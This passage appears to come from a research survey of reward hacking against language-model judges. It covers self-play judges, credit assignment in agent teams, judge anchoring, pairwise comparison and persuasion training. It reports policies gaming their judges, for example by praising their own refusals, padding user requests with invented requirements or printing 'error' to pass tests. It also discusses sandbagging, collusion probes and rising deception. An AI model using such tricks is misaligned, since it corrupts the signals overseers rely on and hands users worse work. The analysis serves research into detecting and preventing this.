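Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, ran the most direct comparison of a frozen judge with a trained one. A "challenger" writes tasks on which the judge will give a "solver" low scores, and the solver learns to score well on them. The judge starts as an existing reward model and learns from pairs of answers, as in Cooper, but without any reference answers. The method decides which answer is better from how each was produced:

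- It prefers the solver's answer to the challenger's, because only the solver has trained at answering.
- It prefers an answer assembled from solved subtasks to one that the solver wrote in a single attempt.

The team checked these assumptions with a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, which was not involved in training. It agreed with the first rule in 88% of pairs at the start and about 66% later. It agreed with the second rule in only 21% of pairs in the first iteration, so training on most of those pairs probably taught the judge the wrong preference. Agreement with the second rule later rose to 70–80%.

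Even with these errors, the trained judge did better. A 4-billion-parameter solver was still improving after ten iterations with the trained judge, but stopped improving after about three with the frozen one. Training the judge raised the solver's final score by 1.66 points on benchmarks with known answers and 4.44 points on open-ended ones. The 1.66-point gain is more trustworthy because language models score the open-ended benchmarks, which include Arena-Hard, where Liu's Llama policy did so well by praising its own refusals.

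The frozen judge seems to have fallen short in these runs because it could no longer tell good answers from better ones. The team stopped each run when benchmark scores began to fall, so we don't know whether the solver would eventually have hacked either judge. The first rule might even help the solver do so. If the solver learns a trick that the challenger doesn't use, the trick appears mostly in the preferred answers, and the judge learns to reward it. The second rule might not correct this, since the solver also writes the answers to the subtasks.

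*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to look for such tricks. Periodically during training, the model reads a sample of the policy's outputs and writes penalties for bad habits that the reward model seems to be rewarding. A judge then applies the penalties to every rollout. In counselling and creative writing, training on the reward model alone kept raising its score but eventually lowered results on external benchmarks. With the penalties, training stayed useful for longer and ended with better results.

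A model that writes penalties after reading many outputs together can notice when most of them share a phrase, while a judge that reads one output at a time can't. The penalties still helped after the team retrained the reward model on the habits they had found, so fixing known weaknesses once was not enough. But this method can only catch habits that the model writing the penalties recognises as bad.

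### One model as question-writer, solver and judge

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Evolve*, went further and had one model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, play all three roles. The proposer writes questions, the solver answers them, and the judge scores both without seeing any correct answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, let $Q$ be the judge's score for a question, $S$ its score for an answer (averaged over several attempts when it sets the proposer's reward), and $F$ a score for correct formatting. The rewards are:

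| Role | Reward |
|---|---|
| Proposer | $\frac{1}{3}Q + \frac{1}{3}(1 - S) + \frac{1}{3}F$ |
| Solver | $\frac{1}{2}S + \frac{1}{2}F$ |
| Judge | $F$ |

The judge receives its full reward for writing exactly one score in the right format, whether or not the score is correct.

Suppose the judge becomes more lenient and adds 0.1 to every score. The proposer gains 0.033 from $Q$ and loses the same amount through $S$, the solver gains 0.05, and the judge's reward doesn't change. No role loses reward overall, but none is directly rewarded for the change either, because training subtracts each role's average reward. Leniency towards a particular style is more dangerous, because training would reinforce the style and nothing in the judge's reward would correct the mistake. The judge's behavior may also shift whenever training updates the other two roles, since all three share the same weights.

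Chen's team report that the model kept improving for more than 250 steps. Its average score on 22 benchmarks rose from 55.3 to 58.5 when it started from 16 questions of its own, and to 59.9 when it started from 967 existing questions, without their answers, and used them as examples for about half of its new ones. These benchmarks have correct answers, so the judge's scores must have carried some useful information.

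That doesn't rule out a drift towards mutual approval. In the experiment by Wells's team, the generator also improved while its judge got worse. 250 steps may be too few, since Su's policy began to exploit its judge only after about 400. The team also found that the proposer learned to write harder questions, but the measure of difficulty came from the same judge, so this finding doesn't count against mutual approval.

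When Chen and colleagues switched off the judge's training, the average fell from 59.9 to 57.2. The judge still changed, because it shared weights with the other roles and they kept training, so this did not test a frozen judge. Switching off its training only removed the judge's practice at formatting scores. The program replaced any score it couldn't read with a neutral value, so part of the drop may come from missing scores.

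The judge also controls which questions enter the training pool, rejecting any with a quality score below 0.7. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) shows how much can depend on this step. In its experiments, one model was trained to write short Python programs and to predict their output. In some runs, a program entered the pool only if it ran successfully and gave the same output twice. With that check, accuracy rose from 0.14 to about 0.7, even when the solver was rewarded only for agreement among its own 16 attempts. Without it, accuracy fell below 0.01 under every reward tested, including one based on the programs' real output. The pool had filled with programs whose output was unpredictable.

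They also let a fraction of the failed programs through. At 5%, the gap between the agreement reward and true accuracy during training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on validation problems held up until the fraction was much higher. A model's benchmark scores can therefore stay high for some time after its training rewards have started to become less accurate. Multi-Agent Evolve has no outside check on its questions, and its main evidence of stability is benchmark scores and a steadily growing pool of questions that its own judge approved.

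A better test would be to have the judge score a fixed set of known right and wrong answers every few dozen steps. If it accepted more of the wrong ones over time, the judge would be drifting. The original model should also score the solver's latest answers, as in Zhou's audit, because a check on the judge alone would miss wrong answers that had become more convincing.

Rewarding the judge for correct verdicts would encourage accuracy, but it requires labels and creates a new problem when the same model also writes the solutions. The model can earn the judging reward by writing solutions so bad that they are easy to reject, which *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls the "Empty Solution Loop". Its verdicts would then be accurate, but it would have stopped trying to solve the problems. Having it judge other models' answers as well would make this strategy less rewarding.

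## Teammates who share one score

When teammates share one score, an agent that exposes an error in the team's work lowers its own reward, so teams might learn to fool judges more readily than single agents do. The only direct comparison of the two is Andrew Park's 2026 Stanford course project, *Strong Sub-Agents in a Monitored “Private” Channel Under a Weak RL Supervisor*.

Park trained language models to solve programming problems, either alone or in teams of three. Each agent was a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with its own LoRA adapter (a small set of extra trainable weights), so teammates could learn different things. They took turns in a group chat, discussing the problem or writing code, until one of them submitted a final answer or they had used eight turns. Their instructions described the chat as private, but a frozen judge, the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, read the whole chat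 and the submitted code and gave a score between 0 and 1.

The judge never saw the unit tests, which are short programs that check whether code works. Park ran the tests separately and kept the results out of training. The measure of judge hacking is again a gap, here the judge's average score minus the true pass rate.

Training used GRPO with four attempts at each problem and lasted 240 steps. Park ran each version with five random seeds and measured the gap on 50 problems from a different public set, HumanEval+.

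### Three ways to divide a score

The three kinds of team differed only in the rule for credit assignment. If $r$ is the judge's score for the team, agent $i$ receives:

| Rule | Reward of agent $i$ |
|---|---|
| Shared score | $r_i = r$ |
| Marginal credit | $r_i = r - \tilde{r}_i$ |
| Separate grades | $r_i = g_i$ |

Here $\tilde{r}_i$ is the judge's score when agent $i$'s contribution is replaced with a newly sampled one and the others stay the same, and $g_i$ is the judge's grade for agent $i$ alone.

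Suppose one agent outlines a plan, another praises the plan, and a third writes the code. The judge gives the team 0.80. A different plan would lower the score to 0.75, a different message in place of the praise would leave it at 0.80, and different code would lower it to 0.50. Marginal credit gives the three agents these differences as rewards (0.05, 0 and 0.30), whereas a shared score gives each of them 0.80.

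Now suppose the code fails every test and the judge gave it a high score only because of its confident comments. The credits stay the same, because they depend on the judge's score and not on the tests.

Marginal credit comes from Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, or COMA, who trained teams of units to fight battles in the video game StarCraft. Their rule compares an agent's action with the average of what it might have done instead:

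$$A_i = Q(s, u) - \sum_{u_i'} \pi_i(u_i')\, Q\big(s, (u_{-i}, u_i')\big)$$

Here $Q$ estimates the team's future reward in situation $s$ if the agents take the joint action $u$, $\pi_i(u_i')$ is the probability that agent $i$ takes action $u_i'$, and $u_{-i}$ is its teammates' actions. In battles with five soldiers on each side, teams trained this way won 81% of the time, compared with 67% for teams whose units all received the same signal. But the reward came from the game itself, so the agents couldn't raise it by persuading a judge.

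### What the gaps support

These are Park's results on the held-out problems, with standard errors across the five seeds:

| Training | True pass rate | Judge's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 0.42 ± 0.11 | 0.58 ± 0.12 | 0.16 ± 0.08 |
| Team, shared score | 0.50 ± 0.06 | 0.75 ± 0.02 | 0.25 ± 0.07 |
| Team, separate grades | 0.48 ± 0.03 | 0.73 ± 0.01 | 0.25 ± 0.02 |
| Team, marginal credit | 0.60 ± 0.03 | 0.63 ± 0.03 | 0.03 ± 0.05 |

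The team with a shared score has a larger gap than the single agent, but the difference is only 0.09 and its standard error is

$$\sqrt{0.08^2 + 0.07^2} \approx 0.11$$

With five seeds per version, the 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly −0.15 to +0.33, so the experiment doesn't show whether a team hacks its judge more or less than one agent does. If the true difference is 0.09 and the runs vary this much, Park would have needed about 28 seeds per version just for the difference to be twice its standard error.

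The effect of the credit rule is much clearer. The gap with marginal credit is 0.22 smaller than with either a shared score (about 2.6 standard errors) or separate grades (about four standard errors). It is also 0.13 smaller than the single agent's gap, but that difference has a standard error of 0.09 and could easily be chance.

Two of Park's other claims look weaker. The gap was the same with separate grades as with a shared score, yet Park concludes that separate grades widen it. Park had predicted that they would give each agent its own target to exploit. A 2026 survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, hypothesizes something similar about adding reward signals in general. Park also writes that the effect of the credit rule grows with training, but the difference between marginal credit and separate grades barely changed between steps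 120 and 240, from 0.21 to 0.22. Over those steps, the gap fell from 0.10 to 0.03 with marginal credit and from 0.31 to 0.25 with separate grades.

As in Zhou's audit, the gap also depends on accuracy. Across all 1,000 held-out evaluations, the judge gave working code an average score of 0.73 and failing code 0.61. If those averages held for every team, a team with a true pass rate of $a$ would have a gap of

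$$0.73a + 0.61(1 - a) - a = 0.61 - 0.88a$$

A team that solves more problems would have a smaller gap even if it wrote the same way. The marginal-credit team's pass rate was 0.10 higher than the shared-score team's, which accounts for about 0.09 of the 0.22 difference. The remaining 0.13 has to come from the judge giving the two teams different scores for equally correct work.

### Why would marginal credit help?

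Park's explanation is that marginal credit ties each agent's reward to its real effect. However, the rule measures that effect with the same judge, and theory gives little reason to expect less hacking from it. Foerster and colleagues prove that subtracting a comparison score doesn't change the expected update, provided the comparison doesn't depend on what the agent itself did. For a fixed comparison score $b$ and a policy that writes text $x$ with probability $\pi(x)$, the subtracted part averages out to

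$$\sum_x \pi(x)\, b\, \nabla \log \pi(x) = b\, \nabla \sum_x \pi(x) = b\, \nabla 1 = 0$$

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) prove the same for teams of language models in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*. Marginal credit can make learning less noisy, but it pushes the team towards the same goal, a high score from the judge. If marginal credit works as intended, it should make a team better at fooling the judge, at least where that is the easiest way to score well.

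The judge scored the marginal-credit team 0.12 lower than the shared-score team, with a standard error of about 0.04. Park adds that the marginal-credit team's score fell during the second half of training while its pass rate held steady. A team pursuing the judge's approval more efficiently should have done the opposite.

Park's version of the rule differs from the theory, which might explain this. StarCraft units act at the same time, but agents in a chat reply to each other. If one agent suggests an algorithm and another turns it into code, replacing the suggestion leaves the code unchanged, so the first agent gets no credit for suggesting a good algorithm. Its credit reflects only how the suggestion affects the judge's reading of the discussion. The comparison score also now depends on what the agent wrote, because teammates' replies to the original message stay in the discussion, so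 the proof no longer applies.

Li, Tian and colleagues avoid this problem. In their teams, a "Thinker" writes notes that a "Solver" uses to answer a maths question. They measure the Thinker's marginal effect by having the Solver answer again without the notes, so the Thinker's credit includes any change in the answer.

Their experiments rewarded correct answers instead of a judge's approval, so the results also suggest how much reducing noise in learning helps by itself. Across four models, marginal credit raised accuracy on MATH500 by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points compared with a shared reward. Llama-3.1-8B, the model Park used, gained 1.6. Results on other test sets were uneven, and one model fell from 57.5% to 45% on a set of competition problems. These are single runs on a different kind of task, but they give little reason to expect that reducing noise alone would produce the ten-point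 difference in pass rate that Park found.

There may be a simpler explanation in how Park applies the rule. According to the paper, each agent's reward $r_i$ multiplies the team's advantage. Taken literally, this has a strange effect under marginal credit. Suppose an agent's message lowers the judge's score by 0.2, and the team ends up one standard deviation below its group's average, an advantage of −1. The product is $(-0.2) \times (-1) = +0.2$, so training makes the harmful message more likely. More generally, when the comparison score is close to the group's average $\bar{r}$, and $\sigma$ is the group's standard deviation, the weight on the agent's text is

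$$(r - \tilde{r}_i)\,\frac{r - \bar{r}}{\sigma} \approx \frac{(r - \bar{r})^2}{\sigma}$$

This value is never negative, so training would reinforce unusually low scores as well as unusually high ones. A team trained this way would have a small gap mainly because it was hardly learning to please the judge. The description may be loose, and the code may compute a proper advantage from each agent's own reward. But the judge's score fell, as one would expect if the code follows the description literally.

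Comparing the teams at the same judge's score would help to separate these explanations. If a shared-score team had an equally small gap when its score was 0.63, marginal credit would only be weakening the training, and a developer could get the same effect simply by stopping earlier. If the shared-score team's gap was still much larger, marginal credit would be leading the other team to write better code.

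### Free-riding, held-back effort and "collusion"

Park ran three further tests, or probes, on the trained agents to look for other explanations. None of them shows why marginal credit helped.

In one test, Park looked for free-riding, where an agent collects its share of the reward while its teammates do the work. Park replaced one trained agent with the original model and measured the change in the judge's score. The teams' scores changed by between −0.02 and +0.03, so no team depended much on any one trained agent. Park takes this as evidence against free-riding, but it could also mean that training had changed none of the agents much.

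The figure for the single agent is −0.16, which matters more than Park suggests. According to the table's caption, a negative number means that the agent wasn't needed, so the judge's score must have risen when the original, untrained model replaced the trained agent. The untrained model would then have scored about 0.74, well above the trained agent's 0.58 and about as high as the teams with a shared score or separate grades. This reading isn't certain, because the text describes the sign differently. If it is right, training a single agent lowered the score the judge gave it, and we can learn almost nothing about learned judge hacking from its gap of 0.16.

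Park doesn't report the gap of an untrained team on the held-out problems. On the training problems, the gaps with marginal credit and separate grades started out about the same, but only the gap with marginal credit then fell. Much of the 0.25 may therefore come from the judge scoring too leniently from the start, rather than from anything the teams learned to exploit.

Park looked for held-back effort, often called sandbagging, by comparing what each agent contributed alone with what it contributed in its team. The difference was 0.43 with a shared score, 0.37 with marginal credit and 0.26 with separate grades. The single agent scored 0.33 on the same measure, although it had no team to hold back in. Park reasonably concludes that there is no clear sandbagging, but the measure seems too crude to detect a moderate amount.

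The last probe, labelled "collusion", used a simple classifier to predict from the words of a chat alone whether the gap was in the higher or lower half. It was right 67% to 74% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. But its best result was for the single agent, which had nobody to collude with. The classifier may have relied on phrases that raise the judge's score, or equally on the topics of hard problems, where the gap is larger because code fails more often.

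### What the judge rewarded

In one of Park's examples, the judge gave 0.8 to a program that failed every test, with the explanation that the team had "iteratively improved their code through discussion and peer review". It also gave 0.8 to a program that was supposed to count how often one string appears inside another, including overlaps. The program used a built-in function that ignores overlaps, so it would find "aa" once in "aaa" instead of twice. The judge gave 0.9 to a malformed one-line answer to a problem about nested brackets.

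The judge gave at least 0.5 to failing code in 40.5% of all evaluations, and less than 0.5 to working code in only 1.3%. Since about half of the programs failed, it gave at least 0.5 to roughly 81% of the failing ones and 97% of the working ones. Park correctly stresses that the errors run in one direction, but any judge that scores nearly everything that high would show the same pattern.

Praise for peer review does suggest how a team could have an advantage over a single agent. A discussion gives the judge something besides the code to approve of, and three agents can make theirs especially convincing by agreeing with each other. Showing the judge only the final code would remove this advantage, if it exists. Park didn't try this, though it would have taken less compute than marginal credit, which requires the judge to do an extra evaluation for every agent in every attempt.

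### Other teams

No other experiment makes the same comparison, but a few show what can happen to teams under similar rewards. In *Scaling Multiagent Systems with Process Rewards*, Li, Ren and Yan (2026) trained three agents, each graded separately, to handle successive stages of a data-science task. A much stronger judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every action from 0 to 10. In the second half of training, the team's success rate stayed at 87.5% on tasks that involve predicting a number, but fell from 56.2% to 43.8% on those that involve predicting a category. The judge had given higher scores to the number tasks from the start, and Li, Ren and Yan suspect that the agents learned to exploit this preference.

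The agents couldn't choose their tasks. The training algorithm compared actions across all tasks, whereas GRPO compares attempts at the same one. Almost anything the agents did on a number task would therefore tend to look better than average, so training would reinforce it. This could happen without any trick that fools the judge. The evidence is also thin, because it comes from a single run and the fall on category tasks amounts to two attempts out of 16.

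Limiting the influence of separate grades is one way to make them safer. Li, Tian and colleagues also tried having the Thinker and the Solver grade themselves and each other, but those grades only slightly adjusted a reward based on the correct answer. The researchers still warn that such grades can be exploited.

Shared scores can work at a much larger scale. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained teams of up to nine agents on 147 kinds of task. The agents shared one set of weights, and all received the same credit. The teams became more capable, but they also found many ways to cheat. In one task, a team had to write an interpreter for the programming language WebAssembly. A program that printed "error" every time earned 75% of the best honest score, and 53 of 225 attempts ended with exactly that result. Most of the cheating that Zarov's team describe exploited automatic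 tests and leaked answers, not a language model's judgement.

The project can't show whether teams cheat more than single agents, because it included no comparable agent trained alone. About a fifth of the training attempts used only one agent, but these updated the same weights as the team attempts, so anything learned in one setting could carry over to the other.

One agent's exploit can also spread to others. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) reports that small models that had learned to hack their rewards could lead stronger models to do the same through shared code and memory. Park's agents read each other's messages throughout, so an exploit could have spread in the same way under any of the three credit rules.

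## When one agent's text is judged beside another's

Park's judge read a team's whole discussion before scoring its code, and sometimes gave credit for the discussion. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) measured this kind of effect directly by changing only the text around a fixed answer.

### The same answer in different company

A model first answered a question, then read six short replies from named people and answered again. The replies were all correct, all wrong in the same way, or evenly split. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, a classifier estimated how strongly the second answers supported the planted error. The estimate was 14.2% with no replies, 32.6% with six wrong ones and 9.0% with six correct ones. Wrong replies therefore raised the estimate more than correct ones lowered it.

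Six judges then rated the second answers from 1 to 5, once alone and once with the replies shown. Mistral-7B tended to rate an answer higher when the replies around it were correct and lower when they were wrong. Four judges, including GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini, did the opposite. The sixth showed almost no such pattern on these questions.

The majority pattern looks like a contrast effect, where an answer seems better next to bad replies. However, the statistical model didn't include whether the answer agreed with the replies, so it can't confirm this. Under a judge like GPT-4o, an agent may gain when the text around its own is worse, while under Mistral-7B it may gain when that text is better. A developer who swaps one judge for another could reverse the incentive without noticing. Guerra and colleagues used simulated replies and didn't train any models, but they warn that a system trained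 on a judge's rewards may inherit the judge's sensitivity to surrounding text.

Another agent's text can also anchor the judge. Zhou's audit found that a judge's own solution shifts towards the answer it is shown. A number alone can have a similar effect. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the prompt also described the text as a revision and gave a previous score, which the researchers had picked at random from below the pass mark. Seven of the eight models then gave lower scores on average. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average fell by 0.71 and GPT-4.1's by 0.41, and the share of texts they passed fell by 22 and 14 percentage points. For three of the eight models, the average changed by less than a tenth of a point.

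Some of the drop may come from the word "revision" or the attempt number, which appeared alongside the earlier score. In a closer look at a few models, the size of that score mattered much less than its presence. In the case tested, neither asking the judge to reason first nor telling it to disregard the earlier score reduced the effect on scores. Scores for code reviews hardly moved, perhaps because a judge can check more for itself when reading code.

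In a system of several agents, the earlier score might come from a reviewing agent whose rating stays in the conversation. If that reviewer competes with the writer, it could lower the writer's reward by giving a low rating, without identifying any faults in the text.

The most direct way for an agent to exploit the judge is to criticize its rival's work, as the critics did when they declared correct solutions wrong. An agent that isn't a critic can make the same kind of claim inside its own answer.

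### What a forced choice brings out

When a judge compares two outputs, it reads each one in the context of the other. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, took pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a public set of conversations, and recorded which answer each of four judges preferred. They then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The judges switched to it in about 35% of cases when they compared the two answers, but in only 9% when the preference came from separate scores.

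Separate scores may be this robust partly because they are coarse. On another set of pairs, matched for quality, the judges gave both answers the same score in 85% to 93% of cases. When they compared the answers directly, they declared a tie in only 2% to 7%, although the prompt allowed ties. Irrelevant features rarely change such coarse scores, but small differences in quality don't show up in them either.

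*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports a similar result for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. When they scored two answers separately, the scores differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of ten on average. Both models still picked winners when asked to compare the answers, and often picked a different winner the next time. *The Comparative Trap* (2024) includes one test of GPT-3.5-Turbo on 319 adversarial pairs. The model was right 46% of the time when it scored answers separately and 42% when it compared them, a difference of only about 12 pairs. Its accuracy fell to 29% when it reasoned before comparing.

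*Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) also found evidence in favour of comparison. Two judges assessed descriptions of simulated landings, and both were more accurate when comparing than when scoring. The stronger judge gave so many descriptions a 0 or a 9 that half of the pairs it scored were ties, whereas its rankings almost never tied. But the test didn't include any attempts to fool the judge. Comparison seems to make a judge more sensitive to small differences of every kind, which helps when outputs differ mainly in quality. A policy in training also searches for whatever else sways the judge, and comparison makes that easier to find.

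### Two attempts to train on comparisons

Kenton and colleagues tried to reduce hacking without a second player by having the judge compare two solutions and rewarding only the one it chose. They hoped that seeing a correct solution would keep the judge from being fooled by a wrong one.

When the judge compared solutions with each other, the policy learned to exploit the judge faster than a policy whose solutions the judge scored one at a time. The team thinks this happened because comparison trained the policy more efficiently towards what the judge preferred, and the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness.

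These runs were preliminary and used the whole set of problems, with no separate half for validation. The baseline used seven votes per solution instead of eight, so that both versions needed the same number of judgments. The team didn't study the outputs closely, so it is unclear which tricks the policy learned.

One weakness of the idea is that a correct rival is often missing, or makes no difference. If a policy solves a problem with probability $p$, two independent attempts differ in correctness with probability

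$$2p(1 - p) \leq \tfrac{1}{2}$$

In the main DeepMind runs, the lone agent's accuracy peaked at 72.6%. At that accuracy, at most 40% of pairs contain one correct and one wrong solution, and fewer if some problems are much harder than others. In the other 60% or more, both final answers are right or both are wrong. The judge must still choose one, so it rewards the policy for something other than a correct answer. An accurate judge that scored each of these solutions separately would give both the same reward, so the policy would not learn to prefer either.

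Reading two texts together did help the judge in Arnesen's experiment with short stories, possibly because one of the two speeches always defended the correct answer.

Liu and colleagues used comparisons in a different way. Their judge compared each rollout with the other seven in its group, and the reward was the rollout's average win rate:

$$r_i = \frac{\text{number of other rollouts that } i \text{ beats}}{G - 1}$$

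Training with comparisons took about six times as long as training with single scores, so the experiment was small. The policy was Llama-3.1-8B, and the two judges were fine-tuned models with 8 billion parameters. The non-reasoning judge agreed with the gold-standard judge on 90.0% of comparisons, and the reasoning judge agreed on 94.8%. As with single scores, only the policy trained with the reasoning judge also scored well with the gold-standard judge.

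On Arena-Hard-V2, that policy used adversarial outputs to score 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, close to OpenAI's o3 at 92.4% and 86.8%. The earlier policy, which praised its own refusals, had done about as well on creative writing but scored only 39.1% on hard prompts.

The new policy also praised itself, but it had learned to restate the user's request with extra requirements that its own answer met. GPT-4.1, the benchmark's judge, tended to treat these as the user's real requirements, which could make the rival's answer look incomplete.

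A policy gains less from learning this when the judge sees its answer alone. Arena-Hard also compares answers, so it tested the new policy in the format used in its training. Comparison may not explain the whole increase from 39.1% to 86.2%, because the new policy's judge was twice the size of the earlier policy's, and there was only one policy of each kind.

### One exploit among eight answers

Comparing rollouts with each other can change the reward an exploit receives. In a made-up group of eight rollouts, one gives a wrong answer with an exploit, four are correct, and three are plainly wrong. A pass/fail judge accepts the exploit and the correct answers, so five rollouts receive a reward of 1 and three receive 0.

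Suppose a judge compares every pair, the exploit beats every other answer, and correct answers beat plainly wrong ones. Answers of the same kind split their wins evenly. The exploit wins all seven of its comparisons. A correct answer beats the three wrong ones and wins half of its three comparisons with other correct answers, for a win rate of 4.5/7, or 0.64. A plainly wrong answer wins one in seven on average. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.30, which gives the advantages in the third column of numbers. The last column shows the result Kenton's team had hoped for, in which the exploit loses to every correct answer.

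| Rollout | Number | Pass/fail | Pairwise, exploit beats everything | Pairwise, correct answers beat the exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, with exploit | 1 | +0.77 | +1.67 | −0.24 |
| Correct | 4 | +0.77 | +0.48 | +0.96 |
| Plainly wrong | 3 | −1.29 | −1.20 | −1.20 |

A pass/fail judge gives the exploit the same score as a correct answer, so training reinforces both equally. When the judge compares answers with each other, an exploit that beats every other answer gets 3.5 times the advantage of a correct answer.

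Whether comparison helps depends on how often the exploit beats a correct answer. If it does so with probability $x$, its overall win rate is $(3 + 4x)/7$, which exceeds one half when $x > 1/8$. Because the exploit also beats the three plainly wrong answers in this group, correct answers would have to beat it at least seven times in eight to stop training from reinforcing it.

Training can also penalize correct answers. If the exploit beats every other kind of answer, a correct answer wins more than half of its comparisons only when the group contains more plainly wrong answers than exploits. Plainly wrong answers become rare as the policy improves. In a group with one exploit and seven correct answers, the exploit's advantage is +2.65 and each correct answer's is −0.38. A pass/fail judge would accept all eight, and the policy would learn nothing from the group.

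Lyu and colleagues used judges that scored each answer separately, and found exploitation only on hard problems. If judges compared answers instead, exploitation could spread to easy problems, provided the policy finds an exploit that beats correct answers.

*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a way to prevent this when a program can check the results. The program first sorts a software agent's attempts into passes and failures. The judge then compares only attempts with the same outcome, and a cap on the judge's reward keeps every pass scored above every failure. In the example, the exploit could still beat the three plainly wrong answers, but not a correct one. The method doesn't work for essays or research plans, because no program can sort them into passes and failures.

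### Competing for customers, voters and readers

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studied competition for approval in tasks with no single right answer. Two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts based on real product descriptions, candidate biographies and news articles, respectively. The prompts told them to stay faithful to the source.

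The model wrote two versions of each item, and GPT-4o-mini used short biographies to simulate 20 people choosing between them. Rejection fine-tuning trained the model to imitate the version that most of these people preferred. Text feedback, the other training method, also trained it to predict what they had thought of both versions.

The abstract pairs each gain in success with a rise in harmful behaviour:

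- Sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%.
- Vote share rose by 4.9%, disinformation by 22.3% and populist rhetoric by 12.5%.
- Engagement on social media rose by 7.5%, disinformation by 188.6% and the promotion of harmful behaviour by 16.3%.

The gains are not directly comparable with the rises in harmful behaviour. The gains are percentage points above an even split with the untrained model, whereas the rises are relative to rates that were often very low. The social media figures all come from one model trained in one way, but the sales and election figures combine different training runs. In sales, the 6.3% gain came from Llama with rejection fine-tuning, whose deceptive marketing rose by 5.7%. The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing came from Llama with text feedback. In elections, the 4.9% gain in votes came from Llama, but the figures for disinformation and populism came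 from Qwen, which gained only 2.4%.

This table keeps model and method together, using text feedback throughout:

| Task | Model | Gain over an even split | Deceptive messages before | Deceptive messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 points | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 points | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 points | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 points | 5.1% | 6.4% |
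| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 points | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 points | 7.8% | 5.5% |

GPT-4o labeled messages as deceptive if they contained unfair or misleading claims in the sales task, or numbers missing from the source in the other two. El and Zou tested each model on 1,024 items, so each increase in the sales task amounts to three or four more deceptive pitches. Qwen's posts with invented numbers rose from about 17 to 49, which is much harder to attribute to chance, while Llama's fell.

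El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, income and similar traits instead of biographies, and the models again became more persuasive. Populism and deceptive marketing rose by 19% and 18% on average, but election disinformation showed no average change, and the promotion of harmful behaviour fell slightly. Real people also preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches to the original's in 56.2% of 925 choices.

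The experiment can't show that competition caused the deception, because El and Zou compared the trained models only with the same models before training. They didn't also train models without competition, which they could have done by having each simulated person rate a single message. Any training for approval might have had the same effect.

Fine-tuning a model on its own outputs might change these rates even without the audience's feedback. With rejection fine-tuning, the share of Qwen's sales pitches that were deceptive rose from 0.9% to 1.4%, while its sales hardly changed. Training another copy on randomly chosen versions would have shown how much of the change was due to the audience.

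### Debate prompts evolved to persuade

In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) found a benefit from competition. They evolved the prompts that told debaters how to argue and left the models' weights unchanged. As in Arnesen's experiment, the debaters argued about a story that the judge couldn't read.

The researchers started with 35 prompts in seven families, including logic, flattery and deception. In each of 20 generations, the prompts competed in a tournament, the weaker half of almost every family dropped out, and a language model wrote variations on the survivors. In the persuasion version, a prompt survived by winning debates, whichever answer it had to defend. In the truth version, pairs of prompts survived by leading the judge to the correct answer.

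Reedi's team measured how much the judge's accuracy fell between the questions used during evolution and new ones. The truth and persuasion prompts differed most with a 7-billion-parameter model and three questions. Accuracy fell by 11.7 percentage points with the truth prompts but rose by 2.3 with the persuasion prompts, a difference of about 14 points. Persuasion did better on this measure in ten of the twelve combinations of model size and number of questions, all except the 72-billion-parameter model on five questions and the 32-billion-parameter model on 100.

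Comparing the judge's accuracy on old and new questions somewhat favours persuasion by design. Selection for persuasion never uses the correct answers, so it can't favour prompts that happen to suit those particular answers. The judge's accuracy should therefore be about the same on both sets of questions, even if the prompts have become no better. Kenton's team saw a similarly small gap in reward when they trained on a judge's votes, even though the policy was hacking the judge. Accuracy on new questions alone is better evidence, and by that measure the persuasion prompts often matched or beat the truth prompts.

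In one run, prompts that won more debates also led the judge to the correct answer more often, with a correlation of 0.89. The researchers had deliberately kept one family of prompts bad, and including it probably strengthened the correlation. In another run, deception prompts overtook logic prompts as the most successful family in the last two generations. Reedi and colleagues advise against selecting for persuasion alone because doing so can reward deception.

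The two studies measured different things, so their results are compatible. The debate study measured whether the judge reached the right answer, which can happen even when both sides make false claims. El and Zou counted the false claims. The competition also differed. In the debates, one side always defended the correct answer, both had read the story, and each could reply to the other. El and Zou's simulated customers saw only the two pitches, and neither seller could point out that the other had invented a detail. Neither study tested a seller whose rival had read the same product description and could reply.

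## Whether learning agents come to collude without agreeing to

No study has yet shown agents that train together learning to collude tacitly against a language-model judge. The closest is *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026), in which prompted agents check each other's work and come to accept it in violation of the rules, but that experiment trained no weights and had no separate judge. The best controlled evidence comes from simulated markets, where researchers can test precisely for collusion and calculate what an agent would earn by behaving differently.

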